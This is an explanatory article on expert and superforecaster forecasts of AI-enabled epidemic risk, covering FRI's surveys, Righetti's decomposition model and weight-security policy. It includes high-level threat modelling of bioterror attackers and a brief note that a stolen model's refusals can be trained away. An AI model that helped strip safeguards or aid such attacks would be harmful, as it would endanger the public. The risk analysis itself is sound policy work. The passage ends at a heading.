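# Expert and superforecaster forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk, and their use in policy

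## What expert forecasts of biological risk are for

Expert forecasts of biological risk are estimates, usually probabilities, of how likely a large epidemic is and how that likelihood would change under different circumstances. Researchers gather them from biologists, biosecurity specialists and people with a record of good forecasting. Since late 2024, several forecasting exercises have focused on whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems that explain and troubleshoot laboratory work could help someone start an epidemic.

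Governments and companies want forecasts of biological risk because they have to make expensive choices before anyone knows how large the risk is. One is whether to pay for strong protection of the files that make up an advanced AI model. Part of the case for paying is that a stolen model might help someone cause an epidemic. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) lists advances in AI among the pressures that make a lethal human-made pathogen more likely, but adds that experts hotly debate the size of the risk.

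### What a thief would gain

Those files hold the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Most users have no copy and instead send their questions to a company's servers. The company can train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that block suspicious exchanges, and close the accounts of people who repeatedly make such requests.

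Theft of a model's weights removes most of these protections. The filters and account checks run on the developer's machines, so a stolen copy runs without them. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but a thief can train it further until it stops refusing. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, because every copy then lacks that knowledge, at least until somebody teaches it back. The developer cannot recall a copy once it is out.

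A weight security mandate would require developers, by law or by contract, to protect against theft of model weights. A developer would typically have to keep the weights on a small number of isolated machines, restrict and log staff access, watch for large outgoing transfers, and pay outsiders to attempt a break-in. The cost depends heavily on the thief. Keeping out a disgruntled employee takes ordinary corporate security, but the strongest versions of a mandate would require keeping out the intelligence service of a large state, which is a much bigger undertaking.

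The biological benefit of protecting a model's weights is the chance that someone would steal them without the protection, multiplied by the amount the theft would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic, multiplied by the number of people the epidemic would kill. If the epidemic would kill a million people, every 0.1 percentage points that a stolen model adds to the yearly probability means 1,000 more expected deaths a year, and every full percentage point means 10,000. (A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points, and also a fivefold increase.) A security budget that looks extravagant if a theft would add 1,000 expected deaths a year may look cheap if it would add 10,000, so the decision can depend on differences between very small probabilities.

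The tests that AI companies run on their own models measure what a model can do, or how much it helps a person do, but they do not supply the middle quantity. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) starts from this gap. Luca Righetti is a researcher at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, and his example is a trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory. That result would not show how many of those graduates would ever want to make the virus, how many the police would catch, or whether the virus would spread.

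### Why past frequencies are missing

Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are very few biological attacks to count. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, as the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, so skill alone evidently does not lead to attacks.

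The count of zero holds for terrorism. Cases in warfare are harder to count because deliberate infections are hard to distinguish from natural outbreaks. In 1763 Jeffery Amherst, a British commander, plotted to spread smallpox among Native Americans with infected blankets. About a hundred people died of smallpox in Ohio Country that year, but it is unclear how many of those deaths his plot caused and how many would have happened anyway.

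Accidents make the count even less certain. Righetti lists the 1977 influenza epidemic as a possible accidental release. The crude rate of human-caused epidemics is 2% a year (one in about fifty years) if that epidemic is counted as human-caused, and zero if it is counted as natural. Which is right depends on a disputed question in virology that statistical methods can't settle.

Fifty years without an event is only weak evidence that the risk is tiny. If the probability of an event is *p* each year, the chance of fifty years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^50. That chance is 86% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and still 47% if the risk is five times higher, at 1.5%, so the record does little to distinguish between the two.

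The record is also incomplete. American state and local police have no general obligation to report ideologically motivated plots that they stop, so some never reach the databases. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving ricin, a plant poison, this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists Righetti consulted felt strongly that the true number of people with such intentions was above ten a year, more than thirty times as many, and ricin is far easier to make than a virus. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and an average taken before the wave would have been far too low.

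Even a complete historical record would be a poor guide to the risk now, because it covers decades in which few people could make a dangerous virus and no AI system could coach them. The question now is what happens if that changes. Analysts can break the problem into steps and look for data on each, but they still have to rely on judgment for the steps that lack data. Righetti points to two studies of nuclear terrorism, by Bunn and by Mueller, that used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

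### How elicitation turns judgment into numbers

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments from people who know a subject. Everyone answers the same precisely worded question separately and explains their answer. In many versions, they then see what the others wrote and may revise. Righetti, for example, asked his reviewers for a low and a high estimate for each step between wanting to cause an epidemic and causing one, circulated the answers and reasons, and let the reviewers revise their estimates.

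Numerical forecasts make expert judgements clearer. If a panel reports "serious concern", a minister has to guess whether it means one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, and two panellists can agree on the wording even if their estimates differ that widely. But a number can carry more authority than the reasoning behind it justifies. Risk analysts have argued for years over whether quantitative assessment suits terrorism at all, and many recommend a "semi-quantitative" approach that always presents the figures with a written account of the threat.

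The exercises covered here recruited experts and superforecasters. Experts were invited for their knowledge of biology, virology or biosecurity, regardless of their forecasting skill; a professor who runs a molecular biology laboratory would qualify. Superforecasters are generalists who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, such as a person who did very well on questions about elections and wars but has no laboratory experience. That record has limits. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes superforecasters as accurate "over short time horizons", and nobody has a track record on epidemics that may come once in several centuries.

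Participants usually give two kinds of forecast. A baseline forecast is the probability they give before being told to assume a particular AI capability or safeguard. A conditional forecast is the probability they give if a specified event or test result occurs. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert baseline is 0.3% a year, and the median conditional forecast is 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The calculation above uses these two rates.

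A conditional forecast estimates the risk if a condition is met, without predicting that it will be. The increase over the baseline can reflect more than the effect of the condition itself. A participant told that AI has matched the virologists may conclude that AI has also advanced in many other ways, and raise the estimate partly for that reason. The increase may therefore overstate the effect of a single event, such as the theft of a particular model.

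The median and interquartile range summarise a group's answers. The median is the middle answer, with half the group above it and half below. If five people say 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.3%, and it would still be 0.3% if the last person had said 2%. The interquartile range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile and holds the middle half of the answers. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a median of 0.3% for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, with an interquartile range from 0.005% to 1%. The top of that range is two hundred times the bottom, and a quarter of the participants answered below 0.005%.

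Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred different events a 10% chance, about ten of them occur. Researchers cannot practically test calibration this way for the risk at issue, because an event with a yearly probability of 0.3% happens about once in 333 years. They therefore test forecasters on related questions that resolve sooner. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first batch from a tournament held in 2022. Good calibration on such questions is encouraging, but it is uncertain whether the skill carries over to rare catastrophes.

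People who need a figure use the forecasts anyway. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against the dangers it may create, uses the 2022 tournament as its "gold standard" for the future risk of biological catastrophe. It says this does not make the forecasts correct, but argues that they are probably the best estimates anyone has. That is a defensible reason to use them, though a weaker one than evidence that they are right.

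### The four exercises

Most of the numerical forecasts come from four exercises. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran three of them. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) covered nuclear war, AI and climate change as well as disease. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then debated them in mixed groups. They could revise their forecasts after each round. Williams discusses the answers on pathogens in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

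The second exercise was the first of the four to focus mainly on AI's effect on epidemics. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh reprinted. Righetti's own panel, which was much smaller, followed within weeks. Its members read a draft of his estimates before giving theirs.

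FRI built the last exercise around a laboratory trial. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, and counted how many in each group completed a set of basic laboratory tasks. The trial was designed to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than without it. FRI asked its participants to predict the trial's results and to say how different results would change their view of the risk of an outbreak.

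| Exercise | Dates | Panel | Question about biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June to October 2022 | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts from several fields | How likely are global catastrophe and human extinction by 2100, from pathogens among other causes? |
| FRI survey on AI and epidemics | December 2024 to February 2025 | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | How likely is a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how do AI capabilities and safeguards change that? |
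| Righetti's review panel at GovAI | March to April 2025 | 6 experts, 5 superforecasters | How likely is it, per year, that a lone attacker or a group of up to five causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths? |
| FRI survey on the laboratory trial | From August 2025 | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists | What will the trial find, and how likely is a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028? |

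Probabilities from different rows can't be compared directly because they are for different events. An attack by one person that killed 50,000 people would count in Righetti's forecast but would kill too few people to count in either FRI survey. A laboratory accident that killed 200,000 would count in the survey on the trial, where "human-caused" includes accidental releases, but not in Righetti's forecast, which covers only deliberate attacks. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

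The table does not include the question about stolen weights. The closest scenario is in the FRI survey on AI and epidemics, where participants supposed that the law required the most advanced models to be proprietary, with their weights kept private. But the scenario also included safeguards against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and mandatory checks by DNA and RNA suppliers on their customers and orders, and weights that a company keeps private can still be stolen.

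## Asking how AI capabilities would change the risk

Williams and colleagues asked survey participants to judge how AI capabilities would change the probability of an epidemic. Each participant gave a baseline forecast, then a forecast conditional on each of several capabilities.

Righetti is one of the study's thirteen authors, so his panel at GovAI was not wholly independent of it. Another is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose forecasting tournaments produced the first superforecasters. Seth Donoughe works at SecureBio, a non-profit that tries to prevent pandemics and that helped create the survey's best-known test. TIME reported that Donoughe was running AI models through this test without the participants' knowledge, so they didn't know how well AI already did on it when they answered.

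### Who answered

FRI recruited its 46 experts from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (an American network of researchers who engineer biological systems), major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and 8 in laboratory biology alone. About four in five had a doctorate.

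The panel was better qualified to judge whether a novice could make a virus than to estimate how many people want to start an epidemic and how many of them the police would catch. Of the 46 experts, 35 had a background in laboratory biology, which is relevant to the first question. The other two call for specialists in terrorism and policing, but FRI does not list police forces, intelligence agencies or terrorism researchers among the places where it recruited.

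Recruiting at workshops on AI and biosecurity may also have raised the forecasts, since people who think the risk is negligible seldom attend them. The 22 superforecasters are a partial check on this, because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) invited them for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, regardless of their views on biology. FRI's summary describes their results as similar to the experts' but gives no separate figures. The similarity is only weak evidence against the idea that the forecasts just reflect the worries of people who chose biosecurity as a career, because a generalist with no laboratory experience would probably begin by reading what the specialists had written.

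### What they forecast

Participants forecast the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That covers an outbreak that kills 150,000 people as well as one that kills 50 million. A probability of 0.3% implies at least 300 expected deaths that year, but a participant who had a far larger epidemic in mind could have meant a hundred times as many.

FRI's summary does not specify whether accidents count toward the risk, although FRI counted them in its later survey on the laboratory trial. Including them would affect how to interpret any increase. For example, if accidents made up half of a 0.3% risk and AI had no effect on them, a rise to 1.5% would mean that deliberate epidemics had become nine times as likely, from 0.15% to 1.35%, while the total risk had risen fivefold.

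After the baseline forecast, FRI gave participants thirteen scenarios about what LLMs could do. In the forecasts that FRI charts, the evaluation takes place in the first quarter of 2026, about a year after the participants answered and roughly two years before the forecast year began.

One group of scenarios concerned tests of knowledge. The best known uses the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, published by SecureBio and the non-profit Center for AI Safety. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test has 322 multiple-choice questions, developed with 57 virologists. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of the questions in their own sub-areas.

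FRI asked participants to suppose that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists. This is a higher threshold than matching the average virologist, partly because a team can pool knowledge from several specialities. FRI also asked about strong AI performance on long-form questions about biological threats, which require written answers.

In other scenarios, AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. This capability is much closer to an actual attack than a good score on a written test, which a model can achieve without any novice succeeding in a laboratory.

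### The forecasts

The table shows the four median expert forecasts that FRI reports most prominently. It also converts each into the average wait for an epidemic, assuming the yearly probability stays constant.

| What the experts assumed | Median forecast for 2028 | One epidemic about every |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 0.3% | 333 years |
| AI matches the best of five virology teams on the VCT | 1.5% | 67 years |
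| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to do so, but AI safeguards and synthesis screening are in place | 0.4% | 250 years |

FRI adds that forecasts rose by similar amounts for some of the other capabilities. All of these probabilities are small in absolute terms. Even after the largest increase, the median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 1.5%.

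FRI's chart includes a 95% confidence interval for each median. The interval estimates how far the median might have moved if FRI had recruited a different 46 experts from the same pool. It does not measure how much the experts disagreed. With the 46 answers sorted by size, a standard method puts the interval at roughly the 17th to the 30th answer, so 16 experts could have answered far below it and 16 far above without changing it. For 22 superforecasters, the same method gives roughly the 7th to the 16th answer, so their median is less certain.

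FRI's summary of this survey doesn't include an interquartile range, which would better indicate how much the 2025 experts disagreed. They probably disagreed widely, as participants in the later survey on the laboratory trial did, but the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% doesn't show that.

The median forecast was 1.5% if AI matched the best team on a written test, but 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus. The second forecast ought to be higher, because making the virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than answering questions about it. The small gap may be noise with 46 respondents, but even equal medians would need an explanation.

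The participants may have regarded troubleshooting as the main obstacle. Donoughe told TIME that safety experts have long seen it as a significant bottleneck for terrorist groups. They may instead have taken a top VCT score as a sign of broad ability across many viruses, and the influenza result as a sign of narrower ability. If so, the 1.5% includes much more than the effect of troubleshooting advice.

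The influenza forecast resembles one from the later survey, in which Parry and colleagues asked participants to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial. The median forecast for a large outbreak was 1.3% if 50% of the people tested completed the core tasks, and 0.3% if only 5% did. A different group of people thus gave nearly the same two numbers as the earlier group, but FRI had already published the earlier figures, and some participants may have used them as a starting point.

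### The safeguard package

FRI asked about two safeguard measures within the influenza scenarios. The first combined private weights for the most advanced models with protections against jailbreaking. The second was a requirement by major economies that DNA and RNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. TIME noted that no law required the companies to check sequences when the survey was published.

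With both measures in place, the median expert put the risk close to the baseline, whether AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make the virus. FRI's headline version of this result mentions the protections against jailbreaking and the screening but leaves out the private weights, so anyone who quotes its 0.4% could miss a large assumption. Several companies release the weights of capable models for anyone to download, but the forecast assumes that the most advanced models can't be released that way.

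The 0.4% also applies to the whole package, so it can't show how much each measure contributes. For example, if screening alone would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.5%, the AI measures alone would cut it to 1%, and the two worked independently, together they would cut it to 0.4%. The combined result would be the same if the AI measures alone cut the risk to 0.5% and screening alone cut it to 1%.

How much a measure lowers the risk can also depend on what is already in place. In the example where screening accounts for most of the reduction, the AI measures lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points if governments adopt them alone, but by only 0.1 points if screening already exists. A government that has to choose one measure therefore needs a forecast for each measure alone as well as one for the package. Even those forecasts would not separate the effect of keeping model weights private from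 the effect of protections against jailbreaking, because FRI presented the two as a single measure. The pairing was sensible because protections against jailbreaking do little for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

The gap of 0.1 percentage points between the 0.4% risk with the full package of safeguards and the 0.3% baseline probably understates the risk AI would still add. Screening would also hinder attackers who had never used AI, so the risk with screening but without the new AI capability should be below 0.3%. If it were 0.2%, AI would still be adding 0.2 percentage points after all the safeguards.

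The 1.25% figure presents a similar difficulty. FRI's summary does not specify whether participants who gave it were assuming no new safeguards or leaving the matter open. Someone who left it open, and thought the package had an even chance of being in place, would have been averaging two possibilities. If the risk is 0.4% with the package, it would have to be 2.1% without it to average 1.25%. The package would then reduce the risk by 1.7 percentage points, twice the 0.85 that the published figures suggest.

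### What a conditional forecast measures

A conditional forecast does not isolate the effect of the condition. For example, a doctor who learns that a stranger recently had a chest scan should think lung disease more likely, even though the scan does not cause it, because people with symptoms are more likely to have scans.

A test result for an AI model is likewise partly a sign of other advances. Forecasters who learned that AI had matched the best team of virologists by early 2026 might also expect better tools for designing proteins, cheaper laboratory automation and stronger AI agents. They could reasonably raise their risk estimates for these reasons, even if they thought answers to troubleshooting questions made little difference.

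FRI's choice of dates strengthens this effect because an attacker in 2028 would presumably use that year's AI models, which would be about two years more advanced than those evaluated. The result from early 2026 therefore matters mainly for what it implies about later models.

An invented example shows how far the rise in a forecast can differ from the effect of the capability. Imagine one forecaster who sees three possible futures:

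| Possible future | Its probability | Risk of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress is fast and AI matches the virology team | 12% | 1.5% |
| AI progress is fast but AI does not match the team | 3% | 1.2% |
| AI progress is slow and AI does not match the team | 85% | 0.1% |

The forecaster multiplies the risk in each future by that future's probability and adds the results to get a baseline of 0.18% + 0.036% + 0.085%, or 0.3% after rounding. The conditional forecast is 1.5%, a rise of 1.2 percentage points. Both forecasts are the same as the median expert's. But when AI progress is fast, matching the virology team adds only 0.3 points to the risk, from 1.2% to 1.5%. Most of the rise comes from learning that progress is fast, so preventing this one capability would reduce the risk by only about a quarter as much as the rise suggests.

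Comparing 1.5% with 0.3% can also understate the effect of the capability, because the baseline already includes some chance that AI will match the team. If a forecaster thinks that chance is 15%, and that nothing else differs between a world with the capability and a world without it, their risk without the capability has to be about 0.09%, because 15% of 1.5% plus 85% of 0.09% is about 0.3%. The capability then raises the risk by about 1.4 percentage points, more than the published 1.2. Some participants may also have lowered their conditional forecasts because they assumed that governments would respond to a result like this with new rules, which would hide part of the danger.

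The safeguard forecasts provide some evidence about which error is larger. If the rise to 1.25% had mostly reflected general trends, such as more people with laboratory skills or violent intentions, restrictions on AI models and DNA orders would have left much of it in place. But the median expert thought these restrictions would bring the risk nearly back to the baseline. This suggests the experts believed most of the added risk would come through AI models and purchased DNA, which supports a substantial causal effect, at least in the influenza scenarios.

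This is not conclusive, because screening would also stop attackers who had no help from AI. The safeguard forecasts are also conditional. If major economies had all agreed to regulate DNA suppliers, governments would probably be taking biological threats seriously in many other ways, such as watching for outbreaks and policing dangerous research. Participants may have counted those benefits when they lowered the risk to 0.4%.

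Press coverage turned the conditional forecast into a causal claim. TIME reported in its headline that current AI could make pandemics five times more likely, and its article presented the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% as a change over the past year. The survey measured how much more dangerous the median expert would consider the world after learning one fact about AI, not how much more dangerous the world had become. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive and a co-author, was more careful in the same article. He said it seemed that "near-term AI capabilities could meaningfully increase the risk", which is a causal claim but gives no multiple.

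Estimating an effect requires asking participants to change one factor and hold the rest constant. Righetti came closer. In his scenario, AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Because he specified how AI would change the attackers' abilities, general progress in AI is less likely to inflate his estimate. His figures are still judgments, and they concern a narrower event than FRI's.

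### A check on the numbers

Probability theory limits which combinations of forecasts one person can hold without contradiction. Call the person's probability that AI matches the virology team *q*, and the risk if AI does not match it *r*. The baseline is an average of the two cases, weighted by how likely they are:

baseline = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Since *r* can't be less than zero, *q* × 1.5% can't be more than the baseline. With a baseline of 0.3%, *q* can be at most 0.3 divided by 1.5, which is 20%. Someone who thought AI had a 50% chance of matching the team, and that the risk would be 1.5% if it did, would get 0.75% from that case alone, so they could not consistently give a baseline of 0.3%.

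The limit of 20% is generous, because it allows no risk at all unless AI matches the team. Few people would accept that, given that accidents and skilled attackers exist already. For more realistic values of *r*, the same equation gives a lower *q*:

| Risk if AI does not match the team (*r*) | Probability that AI matches the team (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.2% | 8% |
| 0.25% | 4% |

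A person who thought AI made a large difference and put the ordinary risk at 0.2% would therefore have given AI about a one in twelve chance of reaching this level by early 2026. This low probability fits the participants' other answers, since most of them did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. The same calculation for the influenza scenario gives a limit of 24% (0.3 divided by 1.25).

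The check can expose a contradiction but can't confirm that a forecast is right. A person could pass it with a baseline of 0.003% and a conditional forecast of 0.015%, or with 10% and 50%, because both pairs have the same ratio.

### Why the group's medians can fail the check

The rule applies to the answers of one person. A group's median baseline and its median conditional forecast may come from different people, so the medians can break the rule even when everybody in the group obeys it. This can happen with as few as three experts, as in this made-up example:

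| | Baseline | Forecast if AI matches the team | Probability that AI matches the team | Highest probability the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 5% | 6.7% |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 50% | 60% |
| Expert C | 2% | 4% | 40% | 50% |
| Median of the column | 0.3% | 1.5% | 40% | 20%, from the medians |

Each expert's forecasts are consistent with one another. The medians look inconsistent, since 40% is twice the limit that they imply, but each median comes from a different expert. Expert B gave the median baseline, Expert A the median conditional forecast and Expert C the median probability that AI matches the team.

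The example also shows a weakness in the "fivefold" figure. The ratio of the group's medians is five, but Expert A expects the risk to rise fifteenfold, Expert B by a factor of 1.7 and Expert C twofold, so the median expected rise is only twofold. To find out how much the typical expert thought the risk would grow, FRI would have to calculate each person's expected rise and take the median. The ratio of medians is convenient and may be close to that number, but it is a different statistic. TIME added a further inaccuracy by attributing the figures to the "average" expert, since an average can be far from the median when a few people give very high answers.

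Testing consistency would require comparing each participant's baseline and conditional forecasts with the probability that the same participant gave to AI matching the team by early 2026. For example, the participants who gave the highest conditional forecasts may also have thought the condition least likely.

### After the condition came true

The 20% limit applied while the test result was still uncertain. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the VCT, so the probability of the condition was close to 100%. In the equation, a *q* of 100% makes the baseline equal to the conditional forecast. Someone who had given 0.3% and 1.5% then has to raise the baseline to 1.5%, lower the conditional forecast to 0.3%, or change both until they are equal.

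Raising the baseline all the way to 1.5% would be correct if the participant had learned only that AI had passed the test. But the participant would also have learned other things, including that AI passed almost a year before the date in the scenario. This implies faster progress than the scenario described and could justify a forecast above 1.5%. The participant might instead conclude that the test was easier for AI than it had seemed, and that a high score was weaker evidence of dangerous ability. The original forecasts don't show which response is right, because FRI collected them before anyone in the survey knew how the condition would be met.

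Later forecasts hint that forecasters did not raise their estimates as much as the earlier conditional forecast implied. In the survey on the laboratory trial, which began after SecureBio had published the VCT results, the median forecast for a large outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. If everyone had followed the earlier conditional forecast, it should have been nearer 1.5%. The later survey also defined the event slightly more broadly, including outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage whatever the number of deaths, which should have raised the median.

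But the panel was made up of different people, with 30 superforecasters and 17 virologists among its 77 members, and they could have started with a lower estimate of the risk than the 2025 experts. Some may not have known about the VCT results, or may have thought they mattered little for hands-on laboratory work. Comparing the two groups can't show whether these explanations are right or whether people didn't update as the conditional forecasts implied. FRI could test this by asking the original participants the original questions again, which TIME reported it planned to do.

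## Asking for the parts of the risk one at a time

A participant who gives one probability for an epidemic has to combine many judgments in their head, such as how many people could make a virus and how many of those would want to. Two participants can both answer 0.3%, one because they think few people have the skill and the other because they think few skilled people would want to make a virus. With decomposition, participants instead estimate each step separately, and a model multiplies the estimates. Participants can overrule the product if it looks wrong to them.

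Righetti used this method to estimate attacks by one person or a group of up to five. His six parameters are the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill.

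### How the multiplication works

Righetti's model divides people into three groups: those with a doctorate in laboratory biology, science graduates (anyone with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) and everyone else who could afford the equipment. In his main AI scenario, AI coaches people in laboratory work and planning, and a panel of judges rates the resulting attack plans satisfactory.

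The table shows his best guesses for the first five parameters, with arrows where AI changes them. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would also overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
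| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.23% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.005% → 0.21% |

The totals are about 0.15% without the AI coach and 1.1% with it. Righetti reports 0.15% and 1.05%. His figures differ slightly because he ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing a random value from the range he considered plausible for each parameter.

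The table shows how much of the risk comes from each group, which a single probability can't. Without AI, people with biology doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk. With the AI coach, science graduates account for about 60%. The coach increases the number of people able to carry out an attack elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are in groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try.

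It also shows how much of the rise depends on things a laboratory trial would not measure. If AI raised the success rate of science graduates from 1% to 11% and changed nothing else, the yearly risk would go from 0.15% to about 0.47%, a third of the full increase. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the success rate of people with biology doctorates, and that twice as many people in the other two groups would try once they knew AI could help. The assumption that attempts would double is plausible, but it is a guess about the psychology of would-be terrorists. Without it, the total would be about 0.7%, so it accounts for nearly half of the increase.

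### A mislabelled step

Righetti's summary tables describe the third row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which is almost certainly a labelling error. His detailed section treats the same figures as success rates and explains why specialists would do better at this step. He also reports that 89,000 people could carry out an attack today. Multiplying the first three rows gives about 98,000 if the third row is a success rate, and about 230,000 if it is the share caught.

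A second inconsistency is harder to resolve. One sentence in the detailed section puts the success rate at 50% for novices who have already made a virus, but the tables list 26%. Using 50% for both of the less qualified groups would raise the risk in the AI scenario to nearly 2% a year.

The phrase "who have already made a virus" matters because multiplication works only if the probability for each step assumes that the attacker has succeeded at the earlier ones. Suppose 10% of a group could manage the laboratory work and 20% could overcome the practical obstacles. Multiplying gives 2%, but if everyone capable of the laboratory work could also handle the obstacles, the right answer is 10%. Several reviewers of a draft pointed this out, and Righetti raised the success rate for novices to allow for it.

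### The review panel

Righetti recruited some of the six experts from people whose published work showed different views of the threat. The six included Gary Ackerman, who founded a division on unconventional weapons at START, a centre for terrorism research, so this panel had some of the expertise on terrorists that FRI did not specifically recruit for in its 2025 survey. FRI recommended the five superforecasters because they had given high-quality answers in that survey, and Righetti did not know their views when he invited them.

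He advised everyone to spend about five hours on the task. Experts received $1,000 and superforecasters $400. For each parameter, they gave low and high values as their 5th and 95th percentiles, meaning they saw a 5% chance that the true value was below the range and a 5% chance that it was above. They gave separate values for each group of people and each scenario.

The software then showed reviewers the result their numbers implied. They could accept or adjust it in a final "all things considered" estimate, for which they gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Several adjusted it somewhat, though the model was a good approximation overall. When reviewers could revise, Righetti also pointed out clear errors to those who had made them.

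A final step that lets reviewers overrule the product is useful because small errors compound. Someone who overestimates all six parameters by 50% gets a product more than eleven times the correct value. But reviewers can correct the product only if they have their own sense of what it should be, which is the judgment that decomposition was meant to replace. One reviewer worried that the process would compound errors, and added "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

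### What the reviewers concluded

The table gives estimates of the yearly probability of an epidemic and of expected deaths per year. The brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For the reviewers, each end is the median of their individual answers, so the brackets show how uncertain a typical reviewer was, not how much the reviewers disagreed.

| | Risk without the AI coach | Risk with it | Deaths without it | Deaths with it |
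|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The 6 experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

Righetti's result differs between versions of the report. The abstract on GovAI's website says the risk might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, figures that are the reviewers' medians in the full report, and puts the resulting deaths at about 10,000 a year.

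The reviewers expected AI to raise the risk by less than Righetti did. He estimated a sevenfold increase, while the median estimate was sixfold among all reviewers and threefold among the experts. Part of the difference is in how many people they thought AI would enable. Righetti expected the number able to make a virus and overcome the obstacles to rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and the median expert expected it to rise from 75,000 to 350,000. One reviewer did not "see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor". Another thought the cost of materials and equipment would still keep many people out. Three thought it too speculative to assume that more people would try, an assumption that accounts for nearly half of Righetti's increase.

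### How the uncertainty grows

The experts' ranges without the AI coach widen as the model adds steps. The number of people able to carry out an attack runs from 20,000 to 238,000, a factor of about 12. The yearly risk runs from 0.01% to 1%, a factor of 100, and expected deaths run from 58 to 237,000, a factor of about 4,000.

Each later step adds another quantity that people know little about. Righetti estimates that between 0.03 and 3 in every million people with biology doctorates would try in a given year, a hundredfold range. His range for deaths in an epidemic, from 100,000 to 10 million, is just as wide. Therefore, even a trial that completely settled the question of laboratory skill would narrow only part of the final range. Righetti thinks government agencies with private information may be better placed to narrow the estimate of intent.

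Decomposition makes it easier to spot implausible answers about intent. Righetti interpreted FRI's survey as implying that between 1 and 100 per million people with biology doctorates attempt an attack each year. His model includes about 19,500 people with doctorates who could carry out an attack, so a rate of 100 per million would mean about two capable attackers a year. That is hard to reconcile with the absence of any terrorist epidemics so far, and he treated the survey's answers as an upper bound.

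### How much the agreement is worth

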